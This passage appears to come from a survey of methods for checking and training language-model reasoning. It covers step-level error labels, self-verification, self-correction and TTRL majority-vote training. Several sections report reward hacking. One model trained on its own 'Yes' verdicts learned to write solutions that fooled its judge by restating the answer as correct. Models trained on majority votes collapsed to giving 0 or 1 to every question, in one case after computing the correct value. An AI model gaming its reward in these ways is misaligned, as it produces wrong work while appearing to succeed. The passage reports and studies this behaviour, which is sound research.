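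Finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on the actions of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error only 65.8% of the time. One reason is that a mistake may become visible only several steps after it was made. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where a mistake is made from the step where it becomes visible. Its method located the first error in 68–81% of the faulty GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, depending on the underlying model.

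Newer automatic methods have improved on plain rollout labels, but a large supply of step labels still helps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer. It outperforms ordinary rollout labels, which average only 27.7 on ProcessBench in its experiments. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) beats a reward model trained in the same set-up, but the Qwen team's model, which uses large-scale step labels, still has the best overall score. Written proofs have no final answer for a rollout to reach, so *LeanPRM* and *FaithSieve* (2026) use formal proof checking as evidence about individual steps.

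Giving an AI judge the correct answer helps less than overall scores suggest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had eight models check 237 solutions to difficult physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the checkers the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. It did not detectably improve their performance on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a reasoning error (the estimate was a fall of 8 points, with an interval that included zero). When seven of the checkers were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions they flagged fell by 66 points, because they were relying heavily on whether the solution's answer matched the one they were given.

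People find the task hard too. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Some of the remaining gap between models and human labels may therefore come from annotators disagreeing about where an error begins.

### Why wrong solutions carry information

Filtering by final answer, as in STaR, discards failed solutions, even those that are correct until a late step. Rollouts can show where a solution's chance of success fell.

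Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measure this with the advantage of a step:

A(step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

Q is the probability of reaching the right answer from a given point in the solution. If a model succeeds 60% of the time when continuing from just before a step and 5% of the time when continuing from just after it, the step has an advantage of −0.55, and training should make it less likely. A step that raises the rate from 60% to 65% has an advantage of +0.05, even if the solution later fails.

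The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They sampled wrong solutions from the fine-tuned models, used rollouts to find the step in each where the chance of success was lowest, and cut the solution off there. They then used direct preference optimisation to train each model to prefer a correct solution to the truncated one.

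Training on the models' own correct solutions, as in the last section, helped about as much as doubling the synthetic data, while training on the truncated wrong solutions helped about as much as increasing it eightfold. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over the original fine-tuning, so the benefit of the truncated solutions came from knowing where they went wrong.

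Extra synthetic data reduced errors slowly. The error rate fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the amount of data. At those rates, eight times as much data removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The share of problems solved within five attempts also rose, but five attempts are too few to tell whether the models learned to solve problems they previously could not solve even with many attempts. The problems and reference answers also came from much stronger models.

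The completer's weaknesses do less harm here than in Math-Shepherd. If a label is meant to show whether a step is mathematically correct, a correct step is mislabelled when the model nearly always fails from that point. But the low value is useful for training that same model, because the model is more likely to succeed by another route. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a process reward model, which evaluates whether a step is correct, and a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed.

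The method can also find bad steps in solutions with right answers. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, and a solution includes the false step that she needs $200 in total before returning to the correct calculation. The rollouts gave this step a low advantage, and adding such cases to the training data further reduced errors on MATH. But if the model usually recovers from a bad step, the estimate is too high and training reinforces the step. Setlur and colleagues also found, on a synthetic path-finding task, that the method gave no benefit when the starting model had memorised its training data, because its rollouts succeeded so reliably that no step stood out as critical.

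The extra information that step labels give about a wrong solution comes from the answer key. Eight rollouts from each of eight steps give 64 comparisons with the key, while an outcome label gives one. If the model can't reach the correct answer from any of those steps, all 64 rollouts fail, and there is no drop in the success rate to show where the error occurred.

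## A model judging its own answers: the generation–verification gap experiments

Rollout labels depend on an answer key. Without one, a model can only sort its solutions by its own opinion of them. Song and colleagues measured how much that helps. They define the generation–verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the generator, g is the judge, and J is expected accuracy. The judge gives each solution a score u_g, which the function w turns into a weight. f[w(u_g)] is the generator's distribution after the reweighting described in section two. When a model judges itself, f and g are the same model.

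The judge in section two's example accepted 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 30% to 63%, a gap of 33 points. If the generator already solves 90% of problems, the same judge accepts 72 right solutions and 2 wrong ones out of every 100. Accuracy rises to 97%, so the gap is only 7 points, although nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement has taken place. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing by the room left for improvement:

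relative gap = average over problems of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If every problem had the same success rate, the relative gap would be 0.47 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

### What the models gained

Song and colleagues used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, because later training can already include some self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and judged each solution once. They compared three ways of judging. In the multiple-choice version, the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the chain-of-thought version, the model writes a short justification, then gives a verdict or a score out of ten. In the tournament version, the model compares solutions in pairs and eliminates the loser each time.

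The researchers calculated the gap directly from the filtered solutions, without training the models on them. When they did train the models, some improved by more than the gap because they also learned to put the answer in the required format.

The table gives results for school word problems from GSM8K. The multiple-choice column shows results after keeping roughly the top fifth of each problem's solutions. For the last two columns, the model writes a justification and then gives a yes-or-no verdict.

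| Model | Accuracy before | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, written verdict | Relative gap, written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 20.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
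| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 4.9 | 4.0 | 13.8% |

The paper concludes that the smallest models can't improve themselves. The results for Qwen-1.5 0.5B clearly support this, but those for the other small models depend on the method. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when it ranked the solutions to each problem, but lost 6.6 when the filter kept every solution the model rated at least 80% likely to be correct. With a 70% threshold, it gained 3.8 points. It gained almost nothing when it judged solutions with written verdicts.

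Under written judging, the relative gap generally grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Song and colleagues call the growth monotonic, though their table has exceptions, such as the dip at Qwen-1.5 14B. Two of the three families of chat-tuned models they tested didn't show the trend. Results on tasks without answer keys do fit it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on pairwise comparisons of their outputs, and the win rate over the starting model rose with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

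A larger model judges answers better, but its own answers are harder to judge. When Song and colleagues varied the judge and the generator separately, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, whose remaining mistakes were harder to spot. The judges were also lenient, and every model gave ten out of ten more often than any other score. Combining three filters (multiple choice, written verdict and written score) and keeping only the solutions that passed all of them raised Qwen-2 72B's gap from about 2.5 points to 3.7.

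### Easy to check in theory

Some tasks, such as recalling facts, have no intermediate steps for a judge to check. On 3,610 trivia questions, no model gained more than 0.8 points from judging its own answers, and one lost 2.3. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. A model that misremembers a fact has no calculation to repeat, so it will tend to judge its wrong answer correct.

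Sudoku should be the opposite case, because solving large puzzles can take exponentially many steps while checking a finished grid takes few. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid, where each row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them and gained 17 points by filtering its grids with its own judgments. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Size alone wasn't enough, since Llama-2 70B solved 0.9% of the puzzles before filtering and none afterwards. Its judgments had removed the few correct grids it produced.

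The filter's effect depends on how much more often the judge accepts right grids than wrong ones:

odds of being right after filtering = odds before × (acceptance rate for right grids / acceptance rate for wrong grids)

If we treat all the puzzles as one pool, Qwen-2 72B's rise in accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% implies that it accepted right grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. With the same ratio, Qwen-2 7B would have risen from 2.1% to about 7%, but it ended at 2.0%. Its low starting accuracy would have limited the gain but can't explain why there was none, so it must have accepted right and wrong grids at about the same rate.

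Complexity theory counts the steps a computer needs if it performs every step correctly. A language model has to carry out the check itself, reading the right four digits for each of the twelve rows, columns and blocks and noticing any repeats. But it can write a plausible-looking check and still declare a column valid when it contains two 3s. If the verdict doesn't depend on the digits, filtering by it won't improve accuracy, even when a correct check would take few steps. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining exposed most models to examples of checked mathematics but not of checked sudoku, though they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

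The trivia result also has limits. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. Recognition also lasted longer than recall when the models were then trained on unrelated facts. GPT 5.4, a stronger model, showed the same pattern on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but when shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

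Those rates probably don't apply to GPT 5.4's own answers, because a model's own wrong scores are the ones it is most likely to judge correct. If they did apply, filtering would raise GPT 5.4's accuracy from 50% to about 87%. Davidson and colleagues tested supplied answers and didn't filter the models' own samples, so their results show that recognition can be better than recall, but not how much a model can gain from judging its own trivia answers.

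### Repeated rounds run out

Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K by training four Qwen-1.5 models on the filtered solutions. Using written verdicts, they found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. With multiple-choice judging, the one model they tested had almost no gap left after one round.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k. The model became more reliable on problems it had often solved, but lost some it had solved only occasionally. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with true labels, pass@k at large k no longer fell. It still fell with a fixed 72-billion-parameter judge. Song and colleagues attribute the loss to judges accepting some wrong answers, which leads the model to gradually concentrate on those and stop producing the rare right ones.

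*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-training with answer-key training on logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. The same model wrote the solutions and judged each one several times, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted.

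Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, started at 31.0%. Three rounds of self-training raised it to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%, so the gains shrank even with the best of several thresholds in each round. A single round with the answer key reached 46.6%, and adding a final answer-key round to the self-trained model brought it to about 53%. The self-trained model had trained only on puzzles with two or three people, but its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight rose from 10% to about 20%. But pass@32 barely changed, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving puzzles that the model could already solve within 32 attempts.

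Model size mattered again. Self-training raised the 1-billion-parameter version from 7.8% to 8.4%, compared with 12.5% using the answer key. The 12-billion-parameter version could also criticise and revise its solutions, and training on the revisions raised it from 47.5% to 52.8%, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached after one round with the answer key. In a separate mathematics experiment, self-training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 500 problems by only 1.6 points. The training problems in that experiment included proofs and other questions whose answers are hard to check.

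### Asking a model to correct itself

A model can also use its verdict to revise a single answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction using this second set-up, which prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

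Even a model with no ability to correct itself can benefit from such a stopping rule. On the five-option questions of CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the true answers were used to decide whether it should try again. Guessing at random among the options not yet tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds and raise accuracy to 87.9%. Without the true answers, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one review.

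Huang and colleagues also criticised the common practice of ignoring the extra computing that a review uses, which could instead generate more independent answers. In their test of several copies of a model debating one another, using nine responses gave 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers gave 88.2%. They also criticised studies that left some of the task's instructions out of the first prompt but included them in the review prompt, so the model was correcting for an omission in the first prompt.

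Later models do better on problems that are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers without outside feedback. In the SAT task, a model assigns true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true, and it can check the result one clause at a time. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The table covers the multiple-choice parts of both.

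| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

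On SAT, the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. The gains on the exam are less convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its right exam answers to wrong ones, and its score rose slightly only because it had so many wrong answers to change. Switching answers at random could produce a gain of that size on a multiple-choice test. The study also doesn't compare revision with using the same compute for independent attempts, so Huang and colleagues' objection still applies.

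Models trained to reason at length gain less from a separate review, partly because they already check their work as they write. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks, measuring how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until a judge accepted its solution. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, and most from a judge in another model family. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Song and colleagues' finding that the benefit grows with scale seems to conflict with these results, but their experiments used older base models.

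Models' bias toward their own solutions also contributes. Reasoning training made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, but better at judging other model families' solutions. Judges were also more likely to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also found that training a model to solve problems doesn't automatically make it better at checking its solutions, although training it only to check them did improve its solving.

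When reasoning models keep checking after reaching an answer, they usually keep that answer, and accuracy improves only slightly. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after each candidate answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of these continuations kept the same answer or replaced one right answer with an equivalent one. The text after the first candidate took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures exclude corrections made before the first answer, so they underestimate the value of checking overall. When the researchers fine-tuned other models on solutions with more rechecking, accuracy rose by about four points, almost entirely because the first answers improved.

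Models may have some ability to correct themselves that they don't use. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same errors either as their own output or as someone else's, and found that they often corrected the errors only when they were presented as someone else's. It calls this difference a blind spot and puts it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

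### When the verdict becomes the reward

Filtering uses a judge's verdict to choose among solutions that the model was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, on GSM8K with the reward

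r(x, y) = log P("Yes" | x, y, "Is the answer correct?"),

where x is the problem and y the solution. The same model, with its current parameters, supplied the probability. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a version trained with the answer key. Some of that rise may be formatting, since the program that measured accuracy counted only answers inside a box.

When the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write solutions that made it answer "Yes" when judging them, by repeating the final answer or asserting that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. Fixing the judge's parameters doesn't reliably prevent this. In shorter runs with a frozen judge from another model family, accuracy also peaked and then declined for two of the judges. A fixed judge can't drift, as section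 two noted, but the model being trained can still learn to exploit it. Averaging the verdicts of four different judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found wording that most of them accepted.

Showing the judge the correct answer on 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly enough. The logarithm in the reward probably helps. Suppose that, without the correct answer, the judge gives a deceptive wrong solution a 99% probability of "Yes" and an honest right one 90%. The deceptive solution then gets 0.1 more reward. If the judge has the correct answer and gives the deceptive solution only 0.1%, the honest solution gets 6.8 more, enough to outweigh about 70 successful deceptions. With these invented figures, showing the answer on 1% of problems would almost balance the incentives, and showing it on 10% would clearly favour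 honest solutions. Rentschler and Roberts tested the remedy only on school arithmetic, where the model can produce plenty of right solutions for the reward to favour.

Other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as its confidence in an answer, can fail in the same way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training succeeds at first and later collapses, and that small datasets prevent the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier work in which training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. It attributes the collapse to shared parameters, which let updates from many problems reinforce the same tendency. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Transfer between problems can help a model solve puzzles harder than those it practised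 on, as it did for Gemma 3 4B, but it can also spread a mistake that the model's own verdicts reward.

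## Training on majority votes with no answer key: TTRL

A model can also do without a judge by comparing its solutions and treating the most common final answer as correct. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning, so named because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers, finds the most frequent one, and gives a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in it and 0 to the rest. TTRL then uses 32 of the solutions for a GRPO update. Each time a question is repeated, the model writes new solutions and the program finds the most frequent answer again, so the labels change as the model learns.

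### A right vote and a wrong one

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to the mask problem, whose answer is 12. Seven end in 12, four in 6, three in 18 and two in 24. The vote picks 12, so the solutions get the same rewards an answer key would give. Each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.13 and each wrong one about −0.88.

On a harder problem, suppose only one of the 16 solutions is correct. Three share a wrong answer, and the other twelve give twelve different wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, so its three solutions get an advantage of about 2.08 each, while the correct solution gets −0.48, the same as the twelve scattered wrong ones. The update therefore makes the shared wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Yet 12 of the 16 rewards are right, because the twelve scattered wrong solutions get 0, as they would with an answer key.

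Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method works on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its votes were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, so most wrong solutions disagreed with it. But the model solved only about 13% of its attempts, so the 92% is not far above the roughly 87% it would have reached by giving every solution a reward of 0, which would have taught the model nothing.

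### Better than its own votes

TTRL raised single-try accuracy for most of the models and tests tried. The table shows accuracy before and after training on each test's questions. AMC is a set of competition problems easier than those in AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
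| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

Some of these gains probably come from learning to finish and present an answer. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on medium-difficulty ones, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on them rose to 71.2%.

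Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out a more puzzling result. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-try accuracy on MATH-500, but it also raised the accuracy of the model's majority vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening on each problem separately can't explain this second gain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement on one problem drives the model towards whichever answer it already gives most often, right or wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote-based reward contains no more information about correctness than the sampled solutions do. If TTRL only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, single-try accuracy should have risen from 46.7% to about 66.4% and stopped, and majority-vote accuracy should not have changed.

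### Every problem moves with the batch

Wilson and colleagues argue against analyzing training one problem at a time, because each training step adds up the gradients from every problem in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and this held for all three models tested.

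A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The coverage claim doesn't account for this transfer between problems. STaR showed the same kind of transfer when practice on short sums made longer ones solvable.

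What matters is whether the errors from many wrong labels add up. Wilson and colleagues split the update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E

G_vote is the update from the votes and G_true is the update that an answer key would give on the same solutions. E is the part of G_vote at right angles to G_true. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. The length of E divided by the length of G_true is the misdirection, R. Shrinkage acts like a smaller step in the right direction, while misdirection turns the step elsewhere. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

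(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

At the start of training, β was −0.055 and R was 0.43, so the two updates were 22 degrees apart. After 20 steps, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24, and the angle had fallen to 14 degrees.

The size of the misdirection depends on how the errors are related:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority vote. The typical size of one problem's error is s_e, and the typical size of one problem's true gradient is s_g. The term ρ_e measures how much the errors of different problems point the same way, and ρ_g measures the same for their true gradients.

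Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, errors and true gradients are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), R is 0.22 with 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If they share a direction (ρ_e = 0.04), R is 0.45 with 256 problems and 0.43 with 2,560. Unrelated errors grow with the square root of the batch size, while the true signal grows almost in proportion to it, so a larger batch makes these errors smaller relative to the signal. A larger batch helps little with shared errors because they grow about as fast as the signal.

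### Measuring the errors

To test this, the researchers recorded a compressed gradient for every solution and calculated what the update would have been under different rewards. They compared updates from separate halves of the problems. Even two updates based on true answers agree only partly, because most of a problem's gradient is specific to that problem. The last column of the table corrects for this, so a value of 1 means that, given enough problems, updates based on votes and on true answers would point in the same direction.

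| Model | True answers against true answers | Votes against true answers | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The estimates are less certain for the Llama models. For the smaller one, the 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 1.07, so the angle could be as large as about 23 degrees.

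Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true labels on the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They flipped an equal share of labels either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
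| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

When 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, a right solution earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3, so the expected update points the same way but is 40% of its full length. When the rule flips 30% of them, every problem pushes the model toward short solutions, and the update points slightly away from the true update. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these solutions, and its errors were no more aligned across problems than those of a random reward.

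Confidence rewards do worse on this test. Self-certainty, a common version, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from treating every token as equally likely, averaged over the solution. It favours confident writing on every problem, so its errors push the update in a shared direction. After a correction for length, the cosine similarity between its update and the true update was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models, but 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models.

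### True answers still end ahead

Votes and true answers gave matching directions at each step, but the resulting models differed. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true answers, using the same 256 problems at each step, and tested both versions on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. After 20 steps, single-try accuracy had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. The much larger rise in the TTRL experiment was measured on the questions the model had trained on.

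Training on majority votes corrected some wrong votes on unseen problems. The starting model's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After training, 13 of those 66 votes (20%) were right, whereas drawing new samples from the starting model corrects a wrong vote about 7% of the time. Only 3 of the other 68 votes went from right to wrong. The model never trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others.

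Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't clearly close the gap with training on true answers. The gap may persist because errors build up from step to step. Errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients. They therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs were short and used one model. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes a Qwen model a favourable choice for this experiment.

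### One answer to every question

Longer training can destroy the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes over 32 solutions per problem. With two sets of training problems, the model reached the same peak accuracy on unseen tests as it did when trained with true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model. After 1,200 steps, the model trained on majority votes wrote incoherent text and gave 1 as its final answer to every problem.

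Ending every solution in 1 earns the highest possible reward, because every solution then agrees with the majority. It is also an extreme case of a shared error, because the same change to the parameters raises the reward on every problem. Models that train on their own verdicts can collapse in a similar way, as the last section described.

TTRL seems to avoid this problem on small test sets for a different reason. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that the model soon settles on one answer to each. All its solutions to a problem then get the same reward, so training stops changing the model. This would explain why accuracy stays high but stops improving once the votes are unanimous. With thousands of problems, there are always some on which the model can still gain reward by giving the same answer more often.

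Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable, and accuracy about as good, when they took the labels from the starting model's votes and never updated them. Wilson and colleagues argue for updating the votes as the model trains. In their experiment, votes from the starting model were almost as accurate as current ones but delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes. The two results are compatible because training on old labels is slower but safer in a long run, since the model can't change those labels by learning to agree with itself.

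### When weak labels are enough

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how far these results depend on the model. They compared small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. They then weakened the supervision by training on as few as eight problems, giving wrong labels to a share of 2,048 problems, or replacing the true labels with a reward based on majority votes or self-certainty.

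They made wrong labels by replacing the true answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as they did with correct labels. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. The Llama models got worse when 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically regardless of the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was learning to produce the false answers as readily as the true ones.

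Models did much worse with no true labels at all. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority votes gave lasting gains only to a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems at first, but after about 500 steps it collapsed and began to answer 0 to every question. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model could evidently still do the calculation, but it received the full reward for answering 0 because the reward depended only on the final answer and all the other solutions also ended in 0.

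The Llama results may be consistent with Wilson and colleagues' finding that votes and true answers update Llama models in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured this before any training, and an update from votes can match the update from true answers without leading to much learning. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama learned less than Qwen from true answers as well. When trained on eight mathematics problems with correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct approached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

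Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues instead point to whether the written steps support the final answer. An AI judge found such support much less often in Llama's correct mathematics solutions, as one would expect if the model had memorised answers without learning how to reach them. The measure is less informative in science, where the steps usually supported the answer for every model. There the researchers could distinguish the models only by counting the different lines of supported reasoning each one produced.

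### Repairing the weak case

Comparing Llama with Qwen can't establish the cause, since the two families differ in many ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore took two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Base and continued the pretraining of one on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned versions of both copies on the same 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Finally, they trained each version with reinforcement learning under three separate conditions: with eight training problems, with 70% of the labels wrong, and with majority votes in place of labels.

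When trained on eight problems or on majority votes, only the versions of the model fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved substantially, and the one with extra pretraining improved most. When 70% of the labels were wrong, the model needed both the traces and the extra pretraining. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions failed in the first two settings, so more mathematical text couldn't replace the traces. Fine-tuning on traces also made the model's steps support its answers more often and kept its training reward rising for longer.

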